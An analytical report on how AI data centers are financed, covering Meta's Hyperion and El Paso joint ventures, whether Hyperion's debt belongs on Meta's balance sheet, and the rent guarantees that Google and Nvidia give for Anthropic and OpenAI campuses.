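A one-step difference in rating explains little of this gap. Lenders to the vehicle took on some risks that Meta's ordinary bondholders don't have, such as those from the accident clause and the untested guarantee. The bonds also had only one rating, while companies usually get two or three for a large sale, and some funds can't buy much debt with a single rating. Beignet was also raising $27.3 billion at once, nearly as much as Meta raised in its own record bond sale that month. A few large investors had to buy most of the debt, which put them in a strong position to ask for more interest.

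According to findvalue23, the price rose by about 10% after the sale. With the repayment schedule assumed here, a price of 110 means a yield of about 5.6%, only slightly above Meta's own. Buyers who hadn't been part of the negotiations therefore accepted nearly the same return from Beignet as from Meta, which suggests that much of the premium was a reward for taking so large an amount.

Pimco made about $2 billion on that rise, according to CRE Daily. If its bonds also gained 10%, it held roughly $20 billion of them, almost three quarters of the issue. BlackRock bought some of its Hyperion bonds for exchange-traded funds, which small savers can buy like shares. The trading firm Citadel Securities handled blocks of up to $500 million, so the debt was easier to resell than most private credit.

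The bonds had lost that gain by July 23, 2026, when they traded at about 96 cents on the dollar, 赵 reported, which implies a yield of about 7.0%. Four days later, by 李's figures, their spread was about 2.25 points, half a point less than that of the new El Paso bonds. The Hyperion bonds' spread was almost the same as at the original sale, and their price was below 100 because interest rates in general had risen. The spread had narrowed sharply after the sale and then widened again, so the first buyers' terms no longer looked unusually generous.

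An investor who bought at the start had collected almost 5% in interest by July, enough to offset the 4% fall in price. For someone who bought near the peak of 110, the price had fallen by about an eighth.

The bonds have probably lost more value since then. In November, Meta had to pay up to 7.5% on its own dollar bonds. If investors also demanded 7.5% on Hyperion's bonds, those bonds would be worth about 92 cents on the dollar. The rent and the guarantee have not changed, so an investor who holds the bonds to maturity still gets 6.58% a year as long as no one defaults.

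### El Paso: the same design at a higher price

Meta repeated the deal in July 2026 with BlackRock, one of Hyperion's lenders, as its partner. The new vehicle is called Sopaipilla Investor. The terms come from Meta's announcement (2026) and the two Wallstreetcn articles.

| | Hyperion, October 2025 | El Paso, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the other 80% | Blue Owl's funds | BlackRock's funds |
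| Capacity | 2.1 gigawatts | 1 gigawatt |
| Development costs | $27bn | $14bn |
| Partner's cash at the start | $7bn | $4.9bn |
| Paid to Meta at the start | $3bn | $1bn |
| Bonds | $27.3bn, due 2049 | $12.55bn, due 2048 |
| Guaranteed value at the start | $28bn | $13bn |
| Campus opens | 2029 | 2028 |
| Lease | Four years, renewable to 20 | Four years, renewable to 20 |
| Spread over US government bonds | 2.25 points | 2.75 points |
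| Yield | 6.58% | About 7.5% |
| Ratings | A+ from S&P | A+ from S&P, AA- from Fitch and KBRA |

In each deal, the guarantee is 3–4% larger than the bonds. It seems to be based on the amount borrowed rather than on an estimate of what the campus would be worth. El Paso borrowed about 90% of its development costs, compared with 101% for Hyperion. El Paso's tenant starts paying sooner, so the vehicle has less interest to cover during construction, which could explain most of the difference.

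The partner's cash again includes borrowed money, and this time Meta said so. The amounts also fit the 80/20 split. Meta contributed $2.3 billion of land and works and took out $1 billion. That left it with $1.3 billion, or 21% of the total, alongside BlackRock's $4.9 billion.

The debt yielded about 0.9 percentage points more than Hyperion's did at its sale, even though it had two ratings equal to Meta's own. Roughly half of the difference came from higher rates on government bonds and half from a wider spread. The half-point rise in the spread costs the venture about $63 million in the first full year, which the rent has to cover.

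Most of the higher cost was probably the extra yield needed to sell another $12.55 billion of similar debt, though Capacity attributed it to lenders who had begun to judge each project on its own economics instead of trusting a well-known tenant. The Hyperion bonds depended on the same tenant under nearly the same terms and were due only a year later, but investors accepted half a point less on them that day. Bank of America counted $270 billion of new AI-related corporate debt by early July, 李 reported, nearly twice the total for all of 2025.

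Meta's executives had told bankers and fund managers that the company might need hundreds of billions of dollars, and they were discussing further financing with Blackstone, another large investment firm.

### Other tenants, other guarantees

Other tenants' promises can also support such a deal. Clifford Chance groups Hyperion with the financing of a Michigan campus for Oracle, as deals whose bonds closely follow the tenant's rating. The Michigan bonds are much weaker than Hyperion's A+ debt because S&P rates Oracle only BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. If S&P lowered that rating again, bonds that rely on Oracle could also lose their investment-grade status.

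When a tenant lacks a strong credit rating, a supplier can provide the guarantee instead. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised $35 billion in June 2026, backed by chip leases and a guarantee from the chip company Broadcom, according to 赵. In July, Nvidia was discussing guarantees of about $250 billion for a data center project for OpenAI in Ohio, 李 reported. Such guarantees carry an extra risk for lenders, because a chip company that sells to AI developers is likely to be short of cash just when its customers can't pay.

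Other companies have borrowed against Meta's payments without a guarantee like Hyperion's. In late November, CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, was preparing a loan of about $4.5 billion to buy Nvidia chips that will run Meta's work at a data center in Dalton, Georgia. The expected yield was 7–7.5%, compared with 18% on CoreWeave's own high-yield bonds, according to Faisal (2026), in *CoreWeave Lines Up a $4.5 Billion Meta-Backed Loan at 7%*. The lenders have a claim on the chips and on payments from Meta, which has committed $14.2 billion to CoreWeave's services through 2031.

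The difference of about 11 percentage points measures how much a contract with Meta is worth to a weak borrower. But Meta's promise to CoreWeave is narrower than its promise at Hyperion. Under CoreWeave's contracts, a customer's duty to pay depends on CoreWeave delivering the service (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *CoreWeave*). At Hyperion, Meta manages the construction itself and pays rent even when the buildings are late. CoreWeave's lenders still need CoreWeave to deliver, and the 18% yield means that investors seriously doubt its future. Their main protections are that the money stays in escrow, outside CoreWeave's control, until it is spent on chips, and that Meta's contract runs for years rather than decades. The chips lose value much faster than a building does.

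In September, CleanSpark, a data center operator developing a site for Meta, sold nearly $2.28 billion of high-yield bonds, its first linked to Meta. It received about $10 billion of orders, according to a report by the Chinese news agency 财联社 on 东方财富网. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* described the same sale as a sign of trouble because CleanSpark had to offer investors big concessions. Both accounts can be right, since better terms attract more orders, as in Meta's own euro sale. A lease with Meta could still attract lenders, but a lower-rated landlord had to offer them expensive terms to cover the risks that Meta hadn't agreed to take.

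## Whether Hyperion's debt belongs on Meta's balance sheet

Meta reported $83.66 billion of long-term debt at the end of June 2026. That total excluded the $27.3 billion that Beignet, the vehicle of Blue Owl's funds, had borrowed for Hyperion. Including it would have raised the total by about a third. US accounting rules on control, leases and guarantees allow Meta to leave the debt out.

As a result, most of what Meta could lose on Hyperion appears only in the notes to its accounts. In the notes for the first quarter of 2026, Meta put its maximum loss at $45.99 billion. The construction figure below is that total minus the other amounts.

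| Part of Meta's exposure, March 2026 | Billions of dollars | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Its 20% stake | 2.37 | Balance sheet |
| Construction payments still to make | about 3.3 | Notes |
| Rent for the first four years | 12.31 | Notes, then the balance sheet from 2029 |
| Guaranteed value of the campus | about 28 | Notes, unless a payment becomes probable |
| Together | 45.99 | About 5% on the balance sheet |

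### Who controls the venture

A company normally consolidates another when it holds most of the votes. Votes matter less in a company that exists to own a single asset, since contracts settle most of its decisions in advance. US rules have a separate test for such companies, known as variable interest entities, and Meta treats the Hyperion venture as one. A company must consolidate the entity if it both has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's results and stands to bear losses or receive gains that could be significant.

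Meta clearly meets the condition about losses, because the guarantee alone could cost it up to $28 billion. It relies on not meeting the other condition, saying it lacks "the power to direct the activities that most significantly impact the Venture's economic performance". Its 2025 annual report, which IFR quoted, has nearly the same sentence.

The answer therefore depends on which activities matter most. *Highlights of the 2025 AICPA & CIMA Conference* (2025), an issue of the accounting firm Deloitte's newsletter Heads Up, summarizes a December 2025 discussion of this question by Ella Karafiat, an accounting fellow at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). For a company that owns one data center, the activities may include building it, leasing it, running it and remarketing it, which means finding new tenants or buyers. Meta manages Hyperion's construction and provides property management,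 but it decided that remarketing matters most, including "negotiations with future lease tenants and individual property sales", and that it doesn't control those decisions.

The short lease supports this conclusion. When the campus opens, the first four years of rent will have a present value of about $10.8 billion, or 40% of the $27 billion development cost. The rest of the campus's value depends on whether Meta stays after that and, if it leaves, on the price or rent the venture can get from someone else. But if Meta stays for 20 years, construction and operations will have mattered more over that time than finding a new tenant or buyer.

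The guarantee also makes remarketing less important. Suppose Meta leaves in 2033, when the guaranteed value is $25 billion. The venture ends up with $25 billion whether the campus is worth $20 billion or $15 billion, because Meta pays the difference. The venture could still fall short after a bad sale, because Meta's payment depends on the campus's fair value, not the sale price. If the fair value is $15 billion and the campus sells for $13 billion, the venture is $2 billion short. Meta says it took expected payments under the guarantee into account, but its note doesn't show how.

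Meta must also show that it isn't in effect the owner during construction. Under the lease rules, a tenant counts as the owner if it controls the unfinished building, for example because it can buy the building at any time, or because it must pay for the work done so far on a building that the landlord couldn't use for anything else. How specialized Hyperion is may therefore matter. Jonathan Weil, a Wall Street Journal columnist who questioned Enron's accounting in 2000, argued in November 2025 that some of Meta's assumptions about control and alternative uses were implausible, according to *Beyond the hype* by deepquarry and McKenna.

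Even consolidation might not put the bonds on Meta's balance sheet. The venture owns the campus, but Beignet, one of the venture's two owners, owes the bond debt. If Meta had to consolidate only the venture, it would report the whole campus as an asset and Beignet's 80% stake as equity held by an outside owner. The bonds would appear only if Meta had to consolidate Beignet too. Commentators mostly overlook this distinction. For example, deepquarry and McKenna write that consolidation would add billions of dollars of debt.

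### Four years of rent or twenty

When the campus opens in 2029, Meta will record the present value of its rent as a liability, but only for the years it is reasonably certain to stay:

liability = yearly rent × [1 − (1 + r)^(−n)] / r

where r is the discount rate and n the number of years. The table assumes that the rent stays at about $3.08 billion a year, a quarter of Meta's first-term commitment, and that Meta pays it at the end of each year. The two rates are the yield on Meta's own long bonds at the time of the deal and the coupon on Beignet's bonds. Meta will have to use a rate that applies in 2029.

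| Years Meta is reasonably certain to stay | Total rent | Liability at 5.44% | Liability at 6.58% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $12.3bn | $10.8bn | $10.5bn |
| 8 | $24.6bn | $19.5bn | $18.7bn |
| 12 | $36.9bn | $26.6bn | $25.0bn |
| 16 | $49.2bn | $32.3bn | $29.9bn |
| 20 | $61.6bn | $37.0bn | $33.7bn |

The 20-year liability is more than three times the four-year one. It is also larger than Beignet's debt, because about a fifth of the rent goes back to Meta as a part-owner.

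Accountants often take "reasonably certain" to mean a likelihood of 75–80% or more. The rules require companies to weigh the economic reasons for staying, such as the cost of moving and any penalty for leaving. Meta has strong reasons to stay at Hyperion, since it may owe billions under the guarantee if it leaves. But it can also argue that the decision is still open. It writes off most servers over five and a half years, so by the end of the first term it will have written off nearly three quarters of the cost of those it installed at the start. That is a natural time to decide whether to buy more, and where to put them. Meta doesn't have to judge whether it is reasonably certain to stay until the leases begin, when it will know much more about its need for computing power.

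If Meta counts only four years and then renews at the last moment each time, its liability will never exceed $10.8 billion, although it will pay $61.6 billion over 20 years.

The guarantee could still make the leases look more like debt. US rules divide leases into operating leases, which are closer to ordinary renting, and finance leases, which are closer to buying with borrowed money. A lease normally counts as a finance lease if the present value of the rent and the tenant's guarantee is at least about 90% of the property's value. With a guaranteed value of $25 billion in 2033, the total for Hyperion would be about $31 billion when discounted at 5.44%, well above the $27 billion development cost. Weil described the leases as operating leases, but companies classify a lease when it begins. The classification wouldn't change the size of the initial liability or free cash flow as Meta reports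 it. Rent on an operating lease reduces operating cash flow in full. With a finance lease, the interest reduces operating cash flow, and Meta also subtracts the principal payments when it calculates free cash flow.

### A guarantee recorded at zero

A company that guarantees someone else's debt usually has to record a liability immediately, equal to what an outsider would charge for the same guarantee. But when a tenant guarantees the value of a building it leases, the lease rules generally apply instead, and the tenant adds to its lease liability only the amount it will probably have to pay. Meta has recorded nothing for its guarantee because payments "are not probable".

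"Probable" here means likely, and accountants often take it to mean a chance of at least 70–75%. If Meta thought it had a 20% chance of paying $10 billion, the expected cost would be $2 billion, but Meta would record nothing. If the chance rose to 80%, Meta would record about $10 billion.

Meta's legal cases show how suddenly such a liability can appear. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) applies a similar test to lawsuits, recording a liability when a loss is probable and Meta can reasonably estimate it. In the spring, the same note disclosed that New Mexico's attorney general planned to seek up to $62.85 billion in penalties in a privacy case. A jury found Meta liable in September, and on October 21 the court imposed a $25 billion penalty. *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta then recorded a liability of undisclosed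 size, although it plans to appeal. With the Hyperion guarantee, Meta could likewise record nothing for years and then have to record a large sum when its AI business is already doing badly.

Together, the lease and guarantee rules can also keep a very likely cost off the balance sheet. Suppose Meta has a 60% chance of renewing after four years, a 25% chance of leaving and paying under the guarantee, and a 15% chance of leaving and owing nothing. Meta would leave out the later rent because renewal isn't reasonably certain, and the guarantee payment because it isn't probable. Critics have a better case here than on consolidation, because Meta can follow both rules correctly and record neither cost, despite an 85% chance of paying one of them.

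### What EY's label means

EY gave Meta's 2025 accounts an unqualified opinion, meaning it believed they followed US accounting rules. It also named the consolidation decision a critical audit matter. Auditors of American public companies use this label for issues that involve important figures or disclosures, that required especially difficult judgment, and that they discussed, or should have discussed, with the board's audit committee. EY wrote that checking Meta's decision was "especially challenging due to the significant judgment required".

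Weil's article in the Wall Street Journal called EY's label a red flag, and GMT8 Press' *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026) called it a warning. IFR said such labels signal a "borderline call". These descriptions go further than EY did. deepquarry and McKenna point out that the auditing standard doesn't link the label to questionable accounting. Auditors often use it for routine subjects that are hard to check, such as uncertain tax positions. The label doesn't rule out aggressive accounting by Meta either, because auditors don't use it to address that question.

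Still, this label deserves more attention than most because it was new for Meta and concerned one unusual deal. By mid-February 2026, deepquarry and McKenna had counted only a handful of S&P 500 companies whose auditors had increased the number of critical audit matters, though many companies had yet to file. However, EY mostly repeated the accounting rule and Meta's own note, so investors learned that the judgment was hard but not what had persuaded the auditor.

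IFR also asked how much influence a large client can have over its auditor, but gave no evidence that Meta had pressed EY. It argued that other companies couldn't rely on Hyperion as a template because another auditor might require consolidation. Meta continued to pursue shared projects, though that is little evidence of what another auditor would decide. In March 2026 it approved a plan to contribute $1.48 billion of data center assets, mostly land and unfinished construction, to another such project, and in July it announced the El Paso venture with BlackRock.

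### Bearing the risk without control

S&P gave Beignet's bonds an A+ rating largely because of Meta's rent and guarantee. Critics argue that if those promises make the lenders safe, Meta must be carrying much of the risk and should therefore show the debt on its balance sheet. IFR asked, "how can something be off-balance sheet while being so clearly on risk?"

Defenders reply that a company can bear a risk without having control. A parent who guarantees a child's mortgage could lose a lot of money but doesn't decide when to sell the house. Consolidating the venture would also put the whole campus on Meta's balance sheet, including the part that belongs to Blue Owl's investors. Hudson Labs, a research firm, lists other companies with similar arrangements. The railroad Union Pacific doesn't consolidate the companies that own the equipment it leases and operates, and Uber doesn't consolidate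 the vehicle fleet operators it invests in. But Uber's maximum possible loss was $1.5 billion at the end of 2025, about a thirtieth of Meta's on Hyperion.

This reply fits the current rule, but the earlier rule was different. After Enron collapsed, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting standards, required a company to consolidate such a vehicle if it bore most of the expected losses or received most of the expected gains. Meta would probably have had to consolidate the venture under that test because of the size of its guarantee. In 2009 the FASB replaced it with the present test, which also requires the company to have power over the vehicle. Meta can therefore be following the rule even if, as its critics say, its balance sheet leaves out a large risk.

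Meta's other defense is that it discloses the commitments, and anyone who reads the notes can find the rent, the guarantee and the maximum loss. But Meta doesn't publish how fast the guaranteed value falls or all the conditions for a payment, so nobody outside the deal can calculate what it would cost Meta to leave in a given year. Hyperion is also easy to overlook among Meta's other commitments. Meta's non-cancelable commitments, which don't include its future leases, rose from $237.67 billion in March 2026 to $454.52 billion in the third-quarter report, according to Rijo.

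IFR found the financing puzzling because Meta had plenty of room to borrow and paid extra to use a separate vehicle. That criticism was fair in February, but by the end of October S&P expected Meta to exceed the debt limit for its rating as early as 2027. Keeping $27.3 billion out of its reported debt then looked more useful, provided that the rating agencies left it out too.

### How rating agencies and rule makers treat such deals

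When rating agencies calculate a company's debt, they generally include the lease liabilities on its balance sheet, and they can add guarantees or future leases if they think the company will have to pay. A four-year lease adds a smaller liability than a 20-year lease once it begins, but an agency can still decide to count more. findvalue23 therefore oversimplified in arguing that dividing the 20 years into four-year terms keeps the agencies from treating Hyperion as debt.

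The choice noticeably affects Meta's rating. Meta's operating income before the legal charge was $22.9 billion in the third quarter, and its depreciation was $6.0 billion in the first. Adding these and multiplying by four gives about $116 billion a year, a rough estimate of the earnings S&P uses. S&P's limit for the AA- rating is debt equal to one year of those earnings.

| What an agency counts for Hyperion | Amount | Share of one year's earnings |
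|---|---|---|
| Four years of rent | $10.8bn | 9% |
| Beignet's bonds | $27.3bn | 24% |
| Twenty years of rent | $37.0bn | 32% |

S&P said Meta could pass the limit in 2027, mainly because of leasing. Hyperion's leases don't begin until 2029, so most of that leasing must be for other data centers, unless S&P counts Hyperion early. Moody's, which didn't rate Beignet's bonds, mentioned the deal in an opinion published on February 23, 2026. The agency criticized "limitations" in the hyperscalers' disclosures, which "may not show the full picture" of what they owe, IFR reported.

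The SEC's staff discussed data centers at the December 2025 conference but didn't say whether any company's accounting was right. Karafiat said the existing rules apply and need careful evaluation. She also warned that the published list of factors for deciding who owns a building during construction isn't complete, so a company can't settle the question by checking its contract against it. deepquarry and McKenna suggest that the SEC may be watching the subject because of the sums involved, or that a company may have asked it privately for advice.

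At that time the FASB was working through nearly 130 letters about 72 possible changes to its standards, according to Heads Up. The board had started three projects as a result, two on digital assets and one on the equity method, which Meta uses for its 20% stake in Hyperion. The equity method project could change how some investors measure such stakes, but it doesn't cover who has to consolidate a vehicle.

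## Google's promises to pay other companies' data center rent

Google has promised to cover rent that other companies owe, whereas Meta's guarantee at Hyperion covered the value of a campus that Meta itself rents. On November 4, 2026, Google agreed to backstop the AI developer Anthropic's rent at a campus in Hawesville, Kentucky, meaning that Google will pay if Anthropic fails to. The landlord, TeraWulf, started out mining bitcoin and now earns most of its revenue from data centers. It wants to borrow far more than its own business could support.

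### How the promise lowers the interest rate

TeraWulf's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $76.2 million, or about $305 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *TeraWulf Revenue Climbs 50.7% as HPC Leasing Reaches 83% of Sales* (2026). In early December it was preparing to sell about $5 billion of high-yield bonds for the Kentucky campus. At 7.5%, the interest would be $375 million a year, more than its current revenue. Lenders therefore depend on Anthropic's rent for the new campus. Constellation Research's *Anthropic inks 20-year lease with TeraWulf* (2026) pointed out that the lease assumes Anthropic will still exist, and be much larger, in 20 years.

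Suppose lenders think a tenant has a 4% chance of failing in any year, and that they would lose half their money if it did. They need about 2 percentage points of extra interest to cover that risk, or $100 million a year on a $5 billion loan. If a stronger company promises to pay the rent if the tenant can't, the lenders lose money only when both companies fail. That can't be more likely than the stronger company failing, which has a chance of, say, 0.1% a year. The extra interest falls to at most 0.05 points, or $2.5 million a year. The promise is worth about $97.5 million a year, which the developer, the tenant and the guarantor can share through lower interest, lower rent and a fee.

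Google's high credit rating makes it a convincing guarantor. It guarantees Anthropic's rent for the data center TeraWulf is building. ServerNews' *Google выступит поручителем по кредиту TeraWulf при строительстве ЦОД для Anthropic* (2026) incorrectly described this as a guarantee of TeraWulf's debt. If TeraWulf overspends and can't finish the buildings, Google owes the lenders nothing.

### The Kentucky leases

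The campus is on the site of a former aluminum smelter, which already has power lines. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic inks $19B AI data center lease with TeraWulf* (2026) noted that new lines can take years to build. Anthropic signed the leases in July for three buildings with 401 megawatts of power for its computers. It will pay about $19 billion over 20 years, an average of $950 million a year, and can renew twice, for five years each time. The rent starts in stages between late 2027 and the second quarter of 2028, as TeraWulf hands over the rooms that hold the computers. Anthropic also pays for the computing equipment, which costs about $10 billion according to *TeraWulf Energy Plan Attachments*, a file at Kentucky's utility regulator.

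TeraWulf plans to add about $1 billion of its own equity to the bonds (Faisal, 2026, *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale*). In July it was seeking only about $3.5 billion of debt (Oladimeji, 2026, *TeraWulf Seeks $3.5 Billion to Build Data Center for Anthropic*). The new total of $6 billion is also well above TeraWulf's development estimate of $4–4.5 billion. Interest until the rent starts would use more than $500 million of the difference.

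Google signed a separate agreement for each building. If Anthropic misses its payments or goes bankrupt, Google can pay the rent due and take over as tenant, according to 智东西's *锁定1276亿大单！谷歌出手担保，Anthropic算力提供方的巨型数据中心开建* (2026). Under certain conditions, Google can instead pay an agreed fee to end the lease. It would then have the right to take the shares of Raylan Data, the TeraWulf subsidiary that signed the leases, and so become the landlord.

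Brinsa (2026) reports in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* that the form of agreement TeraWulf filed with the SEC limits Google's freedom to leave a lease. For the first six years of coverage, Google can't walk away while the tensor processing units (TPUs) in the building, which are AI chips that Google designs, can draw at least half the power reserved for Anthropic's equipment. The limit therefore applies when the building is most useful to Google.

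The agreements may protect lenders for only a small part of the 20 years.

| Period | What lenders can rely on if Anthropic fails |
|---|---|
| Construction, until late 2027 | Unfinished buildings and TeraWulf |
| Handover, late 2027 to the second quarter of 2028 | Google, but only for buildings whose last data hall has begun its lease |
| From then until Anthropic has held a strong investment-grade rating for three months | Google, for all three buildings |
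| The rest of the 20 years | The buildings, and whatever rent a new tenant will pay |

TeraWulf and its lenders bear the risk during construction, which Moadel (2026) stressed in *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases*. At Hyperion, Meta bears most of that risk.

Google's promise could also end soon after it starts, because TeraWulf expects Anthropic to meet the rating condition in 2028. If that happens early in the year, the promise could end before it takes effect for the last building. Faisal mentions no rule that would restore the promise if Anthropic's rating later fell, as Oracle's did in 2026.

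According to The News International's *AI data center developer TeraWulf announces high-yield debt sale* (2026), the bond sale depends on the expectation that Anthropic will soon get an investment-grade rating. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, but the investment firm Blackstone has told investors that the rating might not follow immediately. A delay isn't necessarily bad for lenders, because Google would have to keep covering the rent until then. Lenders would lose the most if Anthropic failed before the buildings opened, or years after Google's promise had ended.

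Anthropic and TeraWulf pay Google fees in return for the promise. Google also gets the first chance to take over the buildings if Anthropic fails. The campus also gives Anthropic a place to install Google's chips.

### Earlier promises and what the developers paid

Google began making these promises in August 2025. The startup Fluidstack, which sets up and runs large groups of AI computers, is the tenant or operator at all four sites.

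| Developer and site | Lease | Rent that Google covers |
|---|---|---|
| TeraWulf, Lake Mariner, New York | 10 years, $6.7bn | $3.2bn |
| Cipher, Barber Lake, Texas | 20 years, after an extension | $1.4bn |
| TeraWulf and Fluidstack, Abernathy, Texas | 25 years, $9.5bn | $1.3bn |
| Hut 8, River Bend, Louisiana | 15 years, $7bn | Payments over the first 15 years |

The TeraWulf figures come from Paul, Weiss, a law firm that advised the company. The Cipher figures come from Fortune (2025) and NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026), and the Hut 8 figures come from Particle.news' *Hut 8 Strikes Google-Backed $7 Billion AI Data Center Deal*.

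In October 2025, a TeraWulf subsidiary sold $3.2 billion of bonds for Lake Mariner, the same amount Google had promised to cover there. The bonds were due in 2030 and had a coupon of 7.75%. Investors ordered more than $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025). Moody's rated the bonds Ba2 and Fitch rated them BB, both two steps below investment grade and far below Google's own rating. Google had covered less than half of the rent, and lenders still needed TeraWulf to finish the buildings and keep them running.

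TeraWulf's 7.75% coupon also shows how much risk Google left with lenders. Alphabet paid 4.1% on notes due in 2031 when it borrowed in February 2026. The difference of 3.65 percentage points costs TeraWulf about $117 million a year. Without Google's promise, TeraWulf would presumably have paid even more, just as CoreWeave pays far more interest on debt that Meta's payments don't support.

TeraWulf will probably have to borrow again to repay these bonds. The Lake Mariner leases bring in about $670 million a year on average, and interest on the bonds takes $248 million of that. Even if TeraWulf had no running costs and put all the rest toward repayment, four full years of rent would cover only a little over half of the $3.2 billion. Any new loan would depend on how lenders in 2030 value a lease with Fluidstack.

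Patrick Fleury, TeraWulf's chief financial officer, said it was too early to comment on pricing for the Kentucky bonds, but he pointed to encouraging early feedback from investors and a yield of about 7% on the company's first project bond. Investors have become more selective about AI debt, however, Faisal wrote, and each extra percentage point of interest on $5 billion would cost TeraWulf $50 million a year.

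In return for some of its earlier promises, Google received 5.4% of Cipher and warrants to buy about 14% of TeraWulf for almost nothing. TeraWulf's market value was about $5.8 billion on November 4, 2026, so 14% of the company was worth roughly $800 million. That is a very high fee for a guarantee, equal to a quarter of the rent Google had promised to cover at Lake Mariner.

But payment in shares loses value when investors turn against AI data centers, which is also when a guarantor is more likely to have to pay. TeraWulf reported a gain of about $728 million in the third quarter because the warrants it had issued became less valuable. The holders of those warrants, presumably mainly Google, lost the same amount. The fees for the Kentucky promise avoid this problem as long as Anthropic and TeraWulf can pay them.

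The four earlier promises also spread Google's risk less than the list of sites suggests. Anthropic uses Lake Mariner through Fluidstack, which will also run the computers at River Bend for Anthropic. ServerNews also names Cipher among the companies providing buildings for Anthropic's purchase of a million TPUs. If Anthropic cut back sharply and stopped paying in Kentucky, Fluidstack could struggle to pay at several sites at the same time.

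### How much Alphabet could owe

At the end of June 2026, Alphabet had given $51.4 billion of guarantees, according to *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). These included $43.8 billion of "credit backstops we have provided to data center VIEs" (variable interest entities, like the Hyperion venture). The four promises in the table total at most about $13 billion, so Alphabet must be supporting many other projects. The Kentucky agreements came later and could add up to $19 billion if Alphabet counts all the rent.

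Alphabet could afford to pay, because the $43.8 billion is only slightly more than its operating cash flow in the third quarter and the rent falls due over many years. If Anthropic failed and all three Kentucky buildings stood empty, Google would pay about $950 million a year, or roughly 0.5% of Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026.

Little of what Google could owe under these promises appears on its balance sheet. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, quoted the US Federal Reserve as saying that strong companies can support weaker projects "without having an immediate, direct effect on the balance sheets". Google isn't the tenant, so it can't use the lease rules that let Meta record its guarantee at zero. It probably has to record the market price of its promise at the start, but that is a small fraction of the maximum it could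 owe.

### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

On August 17, 2026, the chip company Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion for a single campus that the developer SB Energy is building in Ohio, with OpenAI as the tenant. The cap is twice the total of Alphabet's guarantees in June and 30 times the $3.5 billion Nvidia had previously guaranteed, but much less than the roughly $250 billion Nvidia was discussing for the project in July.

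| | Google in Kentucky | Nvidia in Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Size | Leases of about $19bn | Up to $105bn |
| Start | When each building's last data hall begins its lease | As leases begin |
| Trigger | Missed payments or bankruptcy | Specified insolvency, or missed payments that the tenant doesn't make good |
| End | Three months after Anthropic reaches a strong investment-grade rating | Declines over 20 years |

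Nvidia's exposure grows as the leases begin, then shrinks over time. The actual schedule may differ, but if the cap fell in equal steps from $105 billion, Nvidia would still guarantee up to $52.5 billion after ten years. If OpenAI failed when only a third of the leases had begun, and the guarantee had grown in proportion, Nvidia would owe at most $35 billion. Lenders to the other two thirds of the campus would have no claim on Nvidia, just as lenders in Kentucky have no claim on Google during construction.

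Google's promise can end if Anthropic's credit improves. Nvidia's guarantee declines over time, as far as its reported terms show, so a better credit rating alone would not let OpenAI release Nvidia early. This makes Nvidia's guarantee more useful to a 20-year lender and riskier for Nvidia.

### When the guarantor is also an investor and a supplier

Google owns part of Anthropic, designs chips that Anthropic buys, and guarantees Anthropic's rent. This is circular financing, in which a company gives money or credit to a customer that uses it to buy the company's products. In Kentucky, Google guarantees $950 million of rent a year for data center space that can hold about $10 billion of equipment. If that equipment is mainly Google-designed TPUs, some of the money spent on it reaches Google through Broadcom, which sells the chips to Anthropic.

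With such an arrangement, a single fall in demand can cause losses on the investment, the sales and the guarantee together. In an invented example, a chip company owns 10% of an AI developer worth $400 billion, makes a profit of $7 billion a year from selling it chips, and guarantees $2 billion of its yearly rent. If customers lose interest in AI and the developer fails, the chip company loses its $40 billion stake. In the first year it also loses $7 billion of profit and pays $2 billion of rent. The total loss is $49 billion, of which the guarantee accounts for only 4%.

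Circular financing can also make demand look stronger than it is. The supplier reports revenue when it sells the chips, but the cost of the guarantee may appear only years later, if at all. Managers who need higher sales this year therefore have a reason to guarantee tenants that an independent bank would turn down. Nvidia has also agreed to invest in Anthropic, and ServerNews reports that Nvidia may guarantee another site for Anthropic that the cloud company Nscale is trying to finance.

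Lenders have less reason to worry about this than the guarantor's shareholders do. Lenders lose only if the guarantor fails too, so in the example with the 4% chance of failure, the extra interest stays below 0.05 percentage points even if the same crisis ruins both companies. Alphabet's other businesses are large enough for it to keep paying if Anthropic fails. While the backstop lasts, it therefore moves most of the tenant's risk from TeraWulf's lenders to Alphabet.

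The best argument for Google's promises is that Google knows the business and has a use for the buildings. It runs its own data centers and knows what TPUs can do. As Anthropic's supplier and shareholder, it probably also understands the company's finances better than a bond fund does. If Google took over an empty data center, it could move its own work in or rent the computing power to its cloud customers, while a bank would have to find a tenant.

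Whether that would save Google money depends on why Anthropic failed. If Anthropic lost its customers to rivals while people still wanted AI, those rivals, including Google, would need more computing power. Google would take on a 401-megawatt campus that already had a power supply, at a rent agreed in 2026, and might even come out ahead. If overall demand for AI fell, Google would already have too many data centers of its own. It would then lose $380 million a year if it rented the campus out again at 60% of the old rent.

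Nvidia can make only part of the same defense. It knows the industry as well as anyone, but it mainly sells chips and has much less need for a huge data center. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia would have to find a tenant for the Ohio campus among the companies that buy its chips, and in a slump most of them would be trying to get out of their own leases.

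## How central banks count the commitments that are not booked as debt

Google's and Nvidia's guarantees are a small part of what technology companies have promised to pay without recording it as debt. In November 2026, the central banks of the United States, the euro area and Britain each published a total for such promises.

| | Federal Reserve | European Central Bank (ECB) | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|---|
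| Published | November 13 | November 18 | November 26 |
| Total | More than $3 trillion | More than $4 trillion | Just over $4 trillion |
| Companies | Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle | The same seven and Anthropic | "Hyperscalers" |
| Includes recorded debt | No | No | Yes |

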